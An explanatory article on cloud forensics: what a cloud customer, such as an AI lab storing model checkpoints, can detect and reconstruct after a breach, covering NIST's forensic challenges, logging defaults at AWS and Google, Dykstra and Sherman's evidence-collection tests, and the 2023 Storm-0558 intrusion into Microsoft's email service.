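# What customers can detect and reconstruct after a cloud breach

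## What a cloud customer can and cannot see

Cloud computing means renting computing power, storage and software over a network. The provider owns and runs the machines. A customer, or tenant, is an organisation that rents from the provider and usually shares those machines with other tenants it knows nothing about. Renting spares the customer the cost of building data centres, but it limits how the customer can investigate a break-in. A company with its own servers can pull out a disk, read the router's logs and check who entered the building. A cloud customer can do none of this and depends on the provider's records for much of its evidence.

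*NIST Cloud Computing Forensic Science Challenges* (Herman, Iorga and colleagues, 2020), a report for the US standards agency NIST, defines cloud forensics as the use of scientific methods to reconstruct past events in a cloud. Investigators copy logs, disks or memory in a way that lets others check later that nobody altered them (evidence acquisition), and they need a record of who held each piece of evidence and what they did to it (chain of custody). Both are routine when the investigator physically has the machine.

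The problem affects every tenant, but it is especially serious for AI labs that train or serve their models on rented machines. A trained model's weights, the numbers set during training, are stored as ordinary files. Anyone with a copy can run the model, and copying the files leaves the originals in place.

### The layers and who controls them

A rented cloud service is a stack of layers. The lowest are the building, with its locks and cameras, and the hardware (servers, disks and network equipment). Each server runs a host operating system and, in most cases, a hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual machines. A virtual machine behaves like a separate computer to its user and has its own operating system, called the guest. The hypervisor allocates memory and processor time to the virtual machines and can ordinarily read their memory. The application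 runs on the guest operating system and works on data, which is the top layer.

The control plane runs alongside the stack and consists of the provider's systems that create, configure and authorise access to resources. When a customer orders a new server, the control plane checks the requester's identity and permissions, then instructs a host to start the machine. Services commonly use tokens to verify identity. A token is a piece of data that identifies a user, and a service accepts it because the issuer has signed it with a secret called the signing key. Anyone who obtains the signing key can therefore make tokens that look genuine to every service that trusts the key.

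How much of the stack a customer runs depends on what it rents. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011) sets out the division that the industry still uses. With rented infrastructure ("infrastructure as a service"), the customer gets processing, storage and networks and runs its own operating systems and applications, with at most limited control over some network components such as a firewall. With a rented platform, the provider also runs the operating system, and the customer controls only the applications it deploys and perhaps some of their settings. With rented software, such as web-based email, the customer may control only a few user settings. The customer does not manage the underlying infrastructure in any of these cases. It generally does not know where its data is physically stored, though it may be able to choose a country or a data centre.

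Amazon's cloud business, AWS, divides responsibility in the same way. Under its *Shared Responsibility Model*, AWS operates everything from the host operating system and virtualisation layer down to the physical security of the building. The customer's duties vary by service, so one customer can have different duties for different services at the same time. On a rented AWS server, the customer manages the guest operating system, its software and the firewall settings. In S3, AWS's object storage service, which keeps files as named objects in containers called buckets, AWS also runs the operating system and the platform, and the customer only sends requests to an address to store or fetch an object. Microsoft adds that customers always remain responsible for their data, endpoints (the devices that connect), accounts and access management, whatever they rent.

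Those documents divide up the work of securing a system, and the evidence is divided in much the same way. Ruan and Carthy (2013), in *Cloud Computing Reference Architecture and Its Forensic Implications*, put the boundary at the service interface, where the customer's requests enter. The customer has to collect the evidence above it, and the provider the evidence below. The layer of hypervisors and virtual storage is below the boundary, where the customer can't see it, but an investigator needs that layer to connect a virtual machine or a stored object to a physical disk, and to separate one tenant's traces from another's. Ruan and Carthy expected that service providers would inevitably have to provide evidence too, but found that the interfaces for this were still largely undefined.

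### What each layer records

Most of the evidence consists of logs. An audit log records who did what to which resource and when. In a cloud it usually comes in two parts with very different defaults, as Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* shows. Google always logs administrative actions, such as creating a virtual machine or changing someone's permissions, and the customer cannot turn this log off. The data-access log, which records individual reads and writes of stored data, is off by default for every service except BigQuery, Google's database for large-scale analysis. Google gives the size of such logs as the reason, and a customer who enables them may have to pay for the volume. Outside BigQuery, the reading of a file is therefore recorded only if someone turned on the data-access log beforehand.

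The table sorts the evidence by layer. The last column is approximate, since contracts and products differ.

| Layer | Evidence | The customer's position |
|---|---|---|
| Building and hardware | Door, visitor and biometric records, camera footage, disks, router logs | Can request it; an inspection on site is seldom possible |
| Host and hypervisor | Hypervisor event logs; which physical machine ran which virtual machine | Never sees it in normal service |
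| Control plane, actions in the customer's account | Log of administrative actions | Holds it |
| Control plane, the provider's own staff and systems | Records of privileged access, internal alerts | Can request a part where the provider offers a log of staff access; never sees the rest |
| Virtual machine | Operating system logs, disk contents, memory | Holds it with rented infrastructure; otherwise the provider does |
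| Application | Activity and error logs | Holds it with rented infrastructure or a rented platform; with rented software, gets what the provider exports |
| Data | Data-access log | Holds it if logging was on at the time |
| Metering | Usage reports behind the invoice | Holds it |

Evidence in the cloud is available only for a limited time. Every log has a retention period, after which the provider or the customer deletes it. Virtual machines are even shorter-lived, and a customer who shuts one down will lose the contents of its memory and may lose its disk. Herman, Iorga and colleagues (2024) note in *NIST Cloud Computing Forensic Reference Architecture* that investigators apply techniques that need physical machines to machines that exist only as software.

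Even data from the lower rows would leave some questions unanswered. Hypervisors from different manufacturers define and log events differently, and some log hardly any. Herman and colleagues say the use of these logs in forensics is poorly understood.

The evidence in the upper rows also depends on the layers beneath it. *Acquiring forensic evidence from infrastructure as a service cloud computing* (Dykstra and Sherman, 2012) lists, for each layer, how an investigator could obtain evidence and what the investigator must then trust. Someone who collects evidence with forensic software inside the guest operating system must trust that operating system, the hypervisor, the host, the hardware and the network. Someone who examines the virtual disk from the host does not have to trust the guest operating system or the hypervisor. The evidence a customer can gather for itself therefore depends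 on the most components it cannot check. This hardly matters as long as the provider's systems are sound, but if an intruder is inside them, the customer cannot fully rely on its own records.

### Noticing, reconstructing and being told

People often ask whether a company "knew" about a breach, and the word covers several things that need not go together.

Detecting a breach takes an alert, a person who reads the logs, or an outside event such as stolen data turning up for sale. A complete log doesn't help if nobody looks at it. Dwell time is the security term for the period between an intruder's entry and its discovery, during which the intruder can work undisturbed.

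To establish what an intruder took, an investigator needs logs that someone turned on before the breach and that still exist when it is discovered. Without them, a customer can be certain that a breach happened and never find out which files were taken. Logs can also contain a full record of a breach for months before anyone has a reason to read them.

Where the provider can see more than the customer, whether it tells the customer about a breach depends on contracts, the law and its own judgement of what it owes to whom. A provider may detect a breach and reconstruct it completely while the customer knows nothing about it.

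### Two thefts of the same model

Suppose a lab trains a model on rented servers with GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic in training. The training job saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current weights, to a bucket in AWS's object storage every few hours, and a thief wants to steal the latest one.

#### With the lab's own credentials

Malware on a researcher's laptop steals the researcher's credentials. The thief uses them to request each checkpoint file from the storage service, an operation AWS calls GetObject. The credentials are genuine and the researcher has permission to read the bucket, so the control plane authorises every request without any failure on the provider's side.

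What the lab can find after a breach depends on a setting it chose earlier. AWS's audit log service, CloudTrail, keeps recent administrative events without any preparation by the customer. However, it does not log reads of stored objects by default. According to AWS's *Logging data events*, AWS charges extra for logging them, and the customer must explicitly add each type of resource it wants covered. If the lab did this, each entry shows the request, the address it came from, who made it and when, according to AWS's *Logging Amazon S3 API calls using Amazon CloudTrail*. AWS's *Logging options for Amazon S3* explains that entries arrive about every five minutes and that customers can check by digital signature or hash that nobody has altered the log files, a check that is useful for the chain of custody.

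The lab still has to know where to find logged reads. AWS's *Why don't Amazon S3 object-level API actions appear in my CloudTrail* explains that the console's event history never displays them, even when the customer has switched the logging on. The customer has to query the stored log files instead.

The server access log is a cheaper record, which the customer also has to switch on. Unlike CloudTrail, it includes the size of each object and attempts that failed because the credentials were invalid, so it would show a thief trying several old keys before finding one that worked. But entries can take a few hours to arrive, and the log has no integrity check. AWS's *Logging requests with server access logging* says the log is "not meant to be a complete accounting of all requests", and that a customer's usage reports may include requests missing from it. For a lab that had switched on no logging,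 the bill may be the only trace left. Every cloud meters use in order to charge for it, so a jump in reads or in egress (data leaving the network) would appear on the bill as a quantity, but the bill would not identify the thief or the files.

The thief might instead use the credentials to log in to one of the training servers and copy the checkpoint from its disk. The storage log would then show only the training job's usual reads from the usual address. The evidence would be in the server's operating system logs. The lab holds these logs, but an intruder with administrator rights can delete them.

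In either version, the lab owns nearly all the evidence, if any exists. The provider is unlikely to alert the lab, because it has seen a valid customer read its own files. To notice in time, the lab could use a detection service sold by a provider, such as AWS's GuardDuty, which checks reads of stored objects for unusual users, locations or types of request. But even a perfect log identifies only an account, not the person using it. According to Herman and colleagues, investigators often have only the provider's word to connect evidence in a cloud with a particular person, although the customer's device, in this case the researcher's laptop, may also hold a link.

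#### From the provider's side

A thief who works for the provider, or who has broken into its internal network, could copy the checkpoint directly from the storage system, below the interface that receives customers' requests. CloudTrail's data events record operations such as GetObject, and this copy involves no such operation, so the lab would find no record of the theft even if it had bought every available log. Encrypting the stored files makes the theft harder because the thief also needs the key, but if the provider's systems hold the key, someone with deep enough access may be able to get both the files and the key.

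An intruder could also reach the weights through the training servers, because the weights pass through the server's memory in usable form whenever the job loads or saves a checkpoint. Dykstra and Sherman list introspection, which means reading a virtual machine's state from the hypervisor underneath it, as a method of acquiring evidence. An investigator could do this with the provider's help, and an intruder who controlled the hypervisor could do it alone. Introspection requires no login or program inside the virtual machine, so the virtual machine's logs would show only ordinary training activity. Some newer processors can encrypt a virtual machine's memory so that its host can't read it, which prevents this kind of theft if the lab has rented such machines and the protection holds.

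Records of these thefts may well exist. Ruan and Carthy, drawing on an industry list of controls, expect a provider to log access by its privileged users, review those logs at least daily and restrict who can access them. Door records, camera footage and router logs are other possible sources. All of these records belong to the provider. Google shows customers some of this information through Access Transparency, which logs what Google Cloud staff do when they access a customer's content. Because it logs staff actions, an intruder who has taken over an internal system might not appear in it.

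A thief with the provider's signing key would leave a more confusing trail. The thief could forge a token and read the checkpoints as the researcher. If the lab's data-access log is on, it records the reads under the researcher's name, much as it would in the laptop theft, and the lab may spend weeks searching its own machines for a leak that didn't happen there. The caller's address could help distinguish the two cases, but it isn't always visible. Google Cloud replaces it with the word "private" for calls from one service to another inside Google's production network. Only the provider can establish that somebody misused its key.

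So the lab learns of a theft on the provider's side if the provider notices it, works out whose files the thief copied, and chooses or is required to tell the lab. Some labs are downstream customers, which means they rent GPU servers from a company that itself rents from a larger provider. News of a theft from the larger provider then has to pass through both companies to reach the lab.

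## Obstacles to collecting evidence from a shared cloud

To work out who copied its checkpoints, a lab must first collect the logs, disks and memory that might show the copying, in a form that an insurer, regulator or court will accept. NIST IR 8006 (Herman et al., 2020) lists 62 problems that a rented cloud creates or makes worse for investigators.

### How NIST compiled the list

A NIST working group of cloud and forensics specialists from industry, government and universities wrote the list. Its members searched the literature, then pooled and discussed their own suggestions in conference calls and emails. To filter out ordinary forensic problems, they compared each candidate with the five characteristics in Mell and Grance's definition of cloud computing: customers order resources without dealing with a person, reach them over a network, draw them from a shared pool, expand and shrink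 their use quickly, and have their use metered.

Herman and colleagues published a draft of their report in June 2014 and the final version in August 2020. The draft listed 65 challenges, according to NIST's *Digital Crime-Fighters Face Technical Challenges with Cloud Computing*. The group then dropped three that it considered obsolete and did not describe them in the final report. It kept the original numbering, so the final list runs from 1 to 65 but skips 10, 20 and 57.

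The group sorted the challenges into nine categories. Each challenge has one main category, and some also have a related one. The table shows the number of challenges in each main category.

| Main category | Challenges | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | 19 | Finding and copying evidence that moves, disappears or sits on many machines |
| Architecture | 16 | Shared hardware, differences between providers, deleted data |
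| Legal | 12 | Jurisdiction, contracts, subpoenas, privacy |
| Analysis | 6 | Matching clocks, log formats and events |
| Role management | 4 | Connecting an account with a person |
| Standards | 2 | Lack of tested tools and common procedures |
| Training | 2 | Investigators new to clouds, and provider staff new to evidence |
| Incident first responders | 1 | Whether the provider preserves evidence when it responds |
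| Anti-forensics | 0 | Malware and data hiding; only ever a related category |

The list is based on expert judgement and is useful mainly for its explanations of what goes wrong. Most of the literature behind it dates from 2013 or earlier, and the group did not rank the challenges or measure how often any of them had stopped a real investigation.

### Memory, released servers and deleted files

A server's main memory can hold evidence that never reaches a disk, such as running malware, open network connections and the keys that decrypt files. This evidence disappears when the machine stops, so an investigator has to copy it while the machine runs. Herman and colleagues explain why such a copy is hard to defend. The investigator has to load a program into the memory, which changes some of the contents. The machine keeps working during the copying, so nobody can repeat it later and get the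 same result. The program also relies on the machine's own operating system, so the copy may be false if the intruder has installed a rootkit (malware that alters the operating system to hide itself).

GPUs have their own memory, separate from the server's main memory, and it holds most of a model's weights during training. An investigator using a tool that copies only main memory would miss most of the weights the thief was after, along with any malicious program running on the GPU itself.

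Cloud customers also destroy evidence when they routinely release their servers. A lab may start several hundred for a training run and release them automatically when the run ends, to avoid paying for idle machines. Suppose an intruder takes over one of them and copies a checkpoint from it. Traces of the theft may be in the server's memory, in its logs and on its disk. Releasing the server erases its memory and any logs that existed only inside the virtual machine. Herman and colleagues say investigators would not know whether they could recover the remaining traces, or the machine as a whole. The customer may have destroyed the evidence weeks before anyone suspected a theft.

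Deleted files are easier to recover when the investigator has the physical disk. Deleting a file usually removes only the pointer to it, and the contents stay in place until the computer needs the space. If a thief packs a checkpoint into an archive, uploads it and deletes the archive, an investigator with the disk may still find pieces of the archive. In a cloud, pieces may also survive for as long as the lab keeps the virtual disk. But when the lab gives up the disk, the space returns to the shared pool, where another tenant's data can overwrite it. Anything left is then on hardware that only the provider can read. Even if the provider recovers a fragment, someone has to show which tenant it came from, which Herman and colleagues treat as a separate difficulty. If the data was encrypted and the customer has lost the key, whatever is recovered is unreadable.

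### What a snapshot keeps

Customers can guard against some of these losses by taking a snapshot, a copy of a virtual disk at one moment. It contains the files on the disk, the logs the operating system has written there and, usually, remnants of deleted files that have not been overwritten. It leaves out the server's memory, data not yet written to the disk, network traffic and any other disks attached to the server.

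A snapshot also captures a disk at a single point in time. If the intruder wiped the logs on Monday and the lab took its snapshot on Tuesday, the snapshot preserves a disk with wiped logs. Regular snapshots help because the lab can compare Sunday's logs with Tuesday's, but they cost money to store, and few organisations would keep them for every machine in a large training run.

Some virtualisation systems can snapshot a whole running machine. Dykstra and Sherman call this a powerful new option, since an investigator can restore the copy offline and examine it as if it were live. That is hard to do with a physical computer. A snapshot also avoids part of the problem with memory, because many people can examine the same frozen copy.

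A snapshot of a training server's disk helps only if the thief logged in to that server. The disk may then contain a login record or the commands the thief typed. If the theft happened through the storage service, the disk would show no sign of it.

### Evidence that belongs to several customers

Traditionally, investigators who can't get what they need from the outside would seize the machine. In a shared cloud, this would also take other tenants' data, and Herman and colleagues consider it infeasible because it conflicts with those tenants' privacy rights. The provider therefore has to find the customer's data in its systems, separate it from everyone else's and hand over a copy.

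Collecting one customer's evidence from a shared cloud is difficult for the provider and hard for the customer to check. One virtual disk may be spread over many physical disks, possibly in several countries, and an investigator must show that the customer's data was on the disks examined. The provider also has to select the relevant records without disclosing those of other tenants, and the customer has no way of noticing if it leaves out an entry that matters.

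Hypervisor logs could answer many of these questions. For example, a provider may move a running virtual machine from one host to another to balance the load. An investigator tracing that machine needs both hosts' records and the time of the move. Herman and colleagues point out that the amount and quality of logging often depend on a setting as well as on the manufacturer, so two hosts with identical hypervisors could leave very different records. The customer depends on a setting that the provider chose long before the breach, probably for performance or cost.

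### Clocks and file dates

Most reconstructions put events from several logs in order, which works only if the clocks agree. Computers normally set their clocks over the network from a common source, but not every machine does so correctly, and some logs record local time.

Suppose the provider's storage log shows that someone read a checkpoint at 09:02 UTC. The lab's login server, which is set an hour ahead of UTC, shows that a researcher logged in at 10:05, or 09:05 UTC. The login came three minutes after the read, so it appears that somebody else used the researcher's account. But if the login server's clock was four minutes fast, the researcher logged in at 09:01 and was already logged in when the read took place. The logs then no longer suggest a second person. An investigator who doesn't know about the clock error could accuse the wrong person or clear the person responsible.

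Collecting evidence from many machines is an old problem in network forensics. According to Herman and colleagues, the cloud makes it worse by spreading the machines over many regions and adding the customers' own devices at the edge. The logs also come in different formats, with no common standard for exporting them, so an investigator has to convert them before comparing them.

File dates may also be unreliable, because moving a file into a cloud, moving it between systems within the cloud, or collecting it as evidence can change its creation and modification dates. However, clouds produce useful records that an ordinary disk lacks, such as login events and a file's version history.

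### Depending on the provider

A chain of custody normally starts when an examiner takes the disk. The examiner notes the time, copies the disk and computes a hash of the original and of the copy. A hash is a short value that changes if the data changes, so matching hashes show that the copy is exact. Every later handover is also recorded.

With a cloud provider, the examiner's record of the evidence starts only when the customer's examiner receives data that someone at the provider has found and exported. The examiner can show that nobody altered the data after that point, but not where it was beforehand, which staff or partner companies could reach it, or whether it had leaked or become mixed with other data. Herman and colleagues say it may be impossible to determine this without strict controls.

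The provider may not be a competent or trustworthy first responder. Its staff are the first to deal with an incident on its side, and they may care more about restoring service than preserving evidence. Restarting an affected machine can bring customers back online but also erase the only copy of the intruder's program. The provider may also start its own investigation without taking care to keep the evidence intact. In serious cases, it may not report the incident or cooperate at all, for fear of damaging its reputation.

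Evidence can go missing even when the provider acts in good faith. The employees who answer requests for records may not know which logs their systems produce, and there may be too few of them to handle the requests. The contract may neither require the provider to keep evidence nor set a deadline for handing it over, in which case the customer can only ask. Herman and colleagues add that companies benefit from not keeping such records, or from having custodians who know little about them.

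Collecting evidence becomes harder when providers rent from one another. In an example from Herman and colleagues, one company sells email software, a second stores its log files, and a third supplies the infrastructure the second runs on. An investigator has to examine all three, although the customer has a contract with only one of them.

### Tests on a rented server

In 2012, Dykstra and Sherman tested how much evidence an outside investigator could collect from a rented server with the tools investigators already used. They rented a Windows server from Amazon, with a 30 GB disk and 1.7 GB of memory, and installed a web server on it. They created web pages, deleted files and staged a break-in through a weakness in the website. They did the same on a standalone Dell computer to compare what the tools found on the two machines.

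They collected evidence at three levels of the stack:

- **Inside the rented server.** They installed the remote agents of EnCase and FTK, two widely used forensic products. An agent is a small program that sends the contents of the disk and memory to the investigator's computer. They also ran FTK Imager, which copies disks and memory, and two tools that copy only memory, Fastdump and Memoryze.
- **From the hypervisor.** Amazon's customers have no access to its hypervisor, so the researchers built a small cloud of their own with a software package called Eucalyptus. There they used the hypervisor to write a forensic agent directly into the memory of a running virtual machine.
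- **Through the provider's staff.** They copied the rented server's disk into Amazon's object storage and requested an export. They posted an empty hard drive to Amazon, where a technician loaded the data and sent it back.

All the methods returned usable evidence. The EnCase and FTK images contained a correct timeline, including the installation of the web server and the pages the researchers had created and deleted. The table lists how long each method took and which components the investigator had to trust, according to Dykstra and Sherman.

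| Method | Hours | What the investigator must trust |
|---|---|---|
| EnCase or FTK agent, disk and memory | 12 each | The server's operating system, the hypervisor, the host, the hardware and the network |
| FTK Imager, disk only | 12 | The same |
| Fastdump, Memoryze or FTK Imager, memory only | 2 each | The same |
| Copy of the virtual disk, made on another rented server | 14 | The same, but with the second server's operating system in place of the suspect one |
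| Agent written in from the hypervisor | 1 | The hypervisor, the host, the hardware and the network |
| Export by Amazon | 120 | Amazon's technician, the technician's equipment, and Amazon's hardware and software |

The trust listed for the hypervisor method looks too low, because an agent running inside a virtual machine presumably still relies on that machine's operating system to read the disk, however it got there.

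A bigger weakness is that the researchers could not prove that their copies from Amazon were exact, because Amazon supplied no hash of the original disk to compare them with. Amazon's export log listed the size, transfer time and hash of each file, but those hashes were of the exported files, not the original disk. The researchers could therefore show only that the data had not changed in transit. The only images they could verify came from their own small cloud, where they were the provider and had the physical disk.

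Copying the disk on a second rented server comes closest to a method a customer could use without help. The customer takes a snapshot of the suspect disk, creates a new disk from it, attaches the new disk read-only to a clean server and makes an image to download. Because the clean server does the copying, a rootkit on the suspect operating system can't interfere, but the customer still has to trust the layers beneath the operating system, such as the hypervisor.

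The test conditions favoured the tools. The suspect server was still running, the disk was small, and the researchers knew what they would find. They describe no attempt by the staged intruder to deceive the tools, and they assumed that the provider was honest and that nobody had tampered with its systems.

The amount of data would matter much more for an AI lab. Downloads averaged 2.5 GB an hour, so a terabyte would take almost 17 days. Dykstra and Sherman concluded that mailing a hard drive was faster for anything above 240 GB, though by their own figures the break-even point would be at least 300 GB, the amount that could be downloaded in 120 hours. Networks have become faster since then, but storage has grown too, and a lab would normally do better to examine its data inside the cloud than to download it.

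Although EnCase and FTK worked, Dykstra and Sherman advised against using them for remote investigations in a cloud because the tools require too much trust. They preferred collecting evidence through the management plane, their term for the part of the control plane that customers use to start servers and change firewall settings. A customer could download disk images and logs there without relying on the suspect machine. The provider would have to secure the management plane well, because it is reachable from the web and an intruder who got in could collect the same material. They also discussed security chips that can attest to which software a server is running. At the time, few cloud servers could be relied on to have one, and the chips would not detect every change to a program already running.

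Dykstra and Sherman (2013) built a system called FROST for OpenStack, a software platform for running clouds. Its three tools let an investigator obtain virtual disks, logs of requests to the control plane and logs from a virtual machine's firewall. None of them interacts with the operating system inside the virtual machine, so the investigator doesn't have to trust that system.

FROST stores log data in hash trees. It computes a hash for every record, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes the results until a single value remains. Anyone who has kept that value can detect a later change to any record, because the change would produce a different final value. A hash tree cannot detect a record that was false when it entered the tree, or an event that the system never logged. Dykstra and Sherman state that they assume the provider can be trusted. FROST therefore helps against an intruder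 who controls the customer's server, but not against one who controls the provider's systems.

### The forensic reference architecture

Four years after the list of challenges, NIST published a method for applying it, the reference architecture by Herman and colleagues (SP 800-201). Its purpose is forensic readiness, which they define as the ability to collect digital evidence quickly and effectively at minimal cost by dealing with known problems in advance.

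The method also uses a list from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, of 347 functional capabilities that a cloud system may have, such as privileged account monitoring and audit planning. The NIST working group paired each of the 62 challenges with each capability, which made 21,514 pairs. For each pair, it recorded in a table, as yes or no, whether overcoming the challenge would make the capability easier to investigate.

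The group first sorted both lists into technical and non-technical items to keep the number of yes answers manageable. It generally matched technical challenges only with technical capabilities, and non-technical challenges only with non-technical capabilities. Better training of investigators, for example, would help with almost everything, so recording it in the table would not help anyone identify a particular problem to work on. The group allowed exceptions where a legal difficulty has a partly technical solution, or the reverse.

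A customer would start from the spreadsheet that NIST offers for download. For a lab that trains on rented servers, the work might go as follows:

1. The lab deletes the rows for capabilities it doesn't use and adds rows for its own, such as the storage of checkpoints.
2. For each remaining row, it reads off the challenges with a yes. For checkpoint storage, which isn't in the original table, it has to answer the questions in NIST's flowchart itself.
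3. It removes the challenges it has already dealt with. If it copies all server logs to a separate account within seconds, the loss of logs from released servers is no longer a serious concern.
4. It decides what to do about the rest. It can change some settings itself, and others become questions for the provider before the lab signs a contract.

As an example of a fix for deleted log entries, Herman and colleagues suggest a tool that checks log files against digitally signed digests.

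Each yes in the table records the working group's judgement that a difficulty is relevant. The group left it to later work to measure how much each difficulty matters, and the table doesn't show how any particular provider performs. Herman and colleagues do offer a ranking. They label a challenge "specific" if it affects few capabilities and "generic" if it affects most of them, and they argue that specific challenges have more impact on an investigation because they affect a capability more directly. Under this scheme, deleted data, clock errors and released servers are specific. Separating tenants' data, the chain of custody and the provider's conduct as first responder are generic, and so count as less serious. For a customer who suspects a break-in at the provider, the order should probably be reversed, because a clock error can spoil a timeline, but a provider that destroys evidence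 or stays silent can leave the customer without a case to investigate.

### What has eased since 2020

The reference architecture uses all 62 challenges from the 2020 report. This is only weak evidence that none has become obsolete, because the working group built its table on the existing list and did not set out to review it. Some challenges have clearly become easier to manage, at least at the large providers. Customers can check AWS's audit log files for tampering, which is the remedy Herman and colleagues recommend. They can obtain administrative logs for their own accounts without asking anyone, much as Dykstra and Sherman proposed in 2012. Google's log of staff access gives customers a partial view of activity they previously couldn't see.

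Several other challenges have known solutions. Clocks can be synchronised, contracts can require the provider to keep evidence, and a lab can send its logs elsewhere and take a snapshot of a server before releasing it. The problems persist because the customer or provider has to pay for logging and storage, and the work brings no benefit until there is a breach.

When a virtual machine's memory is encrypted, investigators cannot search it for malware from the hypervisor, just as an intruder there cannot read it. Investigators must instead collect evidence from inside the virtual machine, where they depend on an operating system that an intruder may control.

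It is harder to tell which challenges come from sharing hardware, because Herman and colleagues mark the shared pool of resources as relevant to more than 50 of the 62, including the lack of training for investigators. One way to tell is to consider a lab that rented whole physical machines. No other tenant would use those machines, so the provider could in principle hand over a disk or a full copy of the memory without exposing anyone else. Deleted data on the local disks would be safe from other customers until the lab gave the machines back. But if the lab kept its checkpoints in the provider's ordinary storage service, it would still share that system, and the control plane, with other customers.

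A customer who pays for exclusive use of the hardware would still face most of the obstacles to investigating the provider, because those obstacles come from renting. The provider would still own the machines and the records of the layers below the customer.

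## The 2023 theft of email from Microsoft's cloud

In May and June 2023, intruders read email stored in Microsoft's cloud using tokens they had forged with one of Microsoft's own signing keys. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and private experts that reviewed major security incidents. The Board questioned Microsoft, other large providers, several victims and the agencies that investigated.

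Microsoft calls the intruders Storm-0558 and describes them as a China-based espionage group. They got into mailboxes at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments, and into 503 related personal accounts. Their targets included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Customers rent Exchange Online, the mail service the group broke into, so they have only the logs that Microsoft exports to them.

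### An old key and a missing check

Microsoft has separate identity systems for consumers and organisations, and each signs tokens with its own keys. Storm-0558 had a consumer key that Microsoft created in 2016 and planned to retire in March 2021. Microsoft replaced its consumer keys manually and infrequently, then stopped in 2021 after a major outage linked to the manual process. It had no automatic alert for old keys that were still valid.

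The key should have opened only consumer mailboxes, but it also opened organisations' mailboxes because of a mistake in how the mail system checked tokens. According to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), the company began in 2018 to publish the information needed to check consumer and organisational signatures in one place, for applications that serve both kinds of user. Programs then had to check both that a signature was valid and that the key belonged to the right identity system. Microsoft's software library checked only that the signature was valid, but the mail system's developers assumed it did both checks when they moved to the shared list in 2022. From then on, the mail system would accept a request for an organisation's email signed with a consumer key, so the stolen key gave the intruders access to essentially any Exchange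 Online account.

### Why the forged tokens looked genuine

A service that receives a token checks the signature, reads which account the token is for and confirms that it has not expired. A valid signature proves that whoever made the token had the signing key, but not that Microsoft's identity system issued it. The mail system had no list of issued tokens to compare it with. Microsoft also used bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them, without further proof of identity.

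An intruder with a forged token therefore does not need to guess a password or get past a second login step, and does not set off alarms for failed logins. The mail system treats the intruder as a valid user opening email. Storm-0558 also sometimes connected through servers near its targets, probably to make its network addresses look normal.

Other providers had built systems in which such forgeries are harder to make or easier to spot. Google told the Board that it records the tokens it issues in a database wherever it can, so that it can recognise one it did not issue. Amazon's customers sign each request with a key that authorises only that action. Some providers add private data to their tokens so that they can spot a forgery that lacks it. The Board judged that each protection it recommended, including these, would have helped to prevent, limit or detect the intrusion.

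### How the State Department noticed

The State Department's security staff noticed unusual access to its mail systems on 15 June 2023. The next day they received several alerts from a rule they had written themselves and nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". The rule read a log called MailItemsAccessed, which records each time someone opens an item in a mailbox. The department could see this log only because it had bought a premium licence.

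The staff had spent three years dealing with suspicious access to mailboxes. They had used the log to list every application that read the department's email and to learn how each one normally behaved. The alerts exposed the intruders through the identifier of an application that did not normally open mailbox items. The user names on the tokens would not have revealed them.

The department rated the event as moderate and investigated it, although the activity could have been normal and the rule had produced false alarms before. It called Microsoft on Friday 16 June. By 19 June it had established that intruders had read six accounts, including those of staff preparing Secretary of State Antony Blinken's trip to Beijing. The intruders opened six more between 21 and 24 June, during the investigation. The department later found a thirteenth by analysing a server the intruders had rented.

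The US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI say in *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023) that they know of no audit log other than MailItemsAccessed that would have revealed the activity. CISA later reproduced the way the intruders had collected email, except for forging a token, which required the stolen key. It concluded that the intruders could not have avoided leaving entries in the log. The log was therefore reliable evidence for any customer that had it and studied it, but few if any of the other victims had the necessary licence, and the Board heard that few organisations examined the log in detail.

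Microsoft did not detect the intrusion until its customer called. According to the Board, Microsoft could have found the forgeries itself if it had checked for tokens that did not match how its systems generate them.

### Tracing the stolen key's use

Microsoft at first assumed the intruders had stolen a user's credentials or broken into a device. On 26 June it found that they were using tokens signed with the 2016 key, which should no longer have been in use. The Board dates the key's revocation to 24 June, two days before this discovery, and does not explain this order of events.

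Microsoft could then find the forged tokens by searching its logs for the key's signature. Its own systems no longer used the key, so every token signed with it had to be a forgery. The intruders also kept trying the key after Microsoft had disabled it, which helped the investigation. Microsoft believes it identified the exact number of people they targeted.

The start date of the intrusion is less certain. Microsoft published 15 May as the date of the first access, but the Board heard that the intruders may have started earlier, because that date was based on logs that Microsoft normally kept for 30 days. When the State Department called in mid-June, such logs would have gone back only to about mid-May, so the published date may simply be when the surviving records began.

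The stolen key could also have given the intruders access to other Microsoft applications and to other companies' applications that relied on Microsoft to identify users. Microsoft was confident, based on its logs and its tracking of the group, that the intruders had used the key only on Exchange Online. The security company Wiz and CISA both found that Microsoft's first public statements had not made clear how widely the key could be used. Customers of those other applications could not search Microsoft's logs and had to accept its conclusion.

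### The unexplained theft of the key

Microsoft knew how the intruders had used the key but not how they had got it. The company drew up 46 hypotheses, including that an insider had copied the key when Microsoft created it and that an attacker had broken the encryption with a quantum computer. It assigned a team to each hypothesis to establish how the theft could have happened that way, show that it no longer could, and show that Microsoft would now detect it. Nine months later the work was still going on, and the Board concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when Storm-0558 had obtained the key.

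Microsoft suspected a connection with an earlier intrusion. In 2020 it had bought Affirmed Networks and given an Affirmed engineer access to its corporate network. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had compromised the engineer's device before the purchase. Between April and August 2021 the group used this access to enter the network, where it looked for documents about Microsoft's identity systems. This was the only other intrusion by the group that Microsoft knew of, and the group's choice of documents suggests an interest in signing keys. But Microsoft had no direct evidence linking the two incidents.

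On 6 September 2023, Microsoft published an explanation based on that intrusion. A consumer signing system had crashed in April 2021, and the computer had saved a copy of the program's memory, known as a crash dump. Microsoft said that a software error had left the key in the dump, that staff had moved the dump to the corporate network to study the crash, and that its scanning tools had missed the key. The engineer's compromised account had access to where the dump was stored. Microsoft admitted that it had no logs of the theft because it had not kept them long enough, but said the key was most probably stolen this way.

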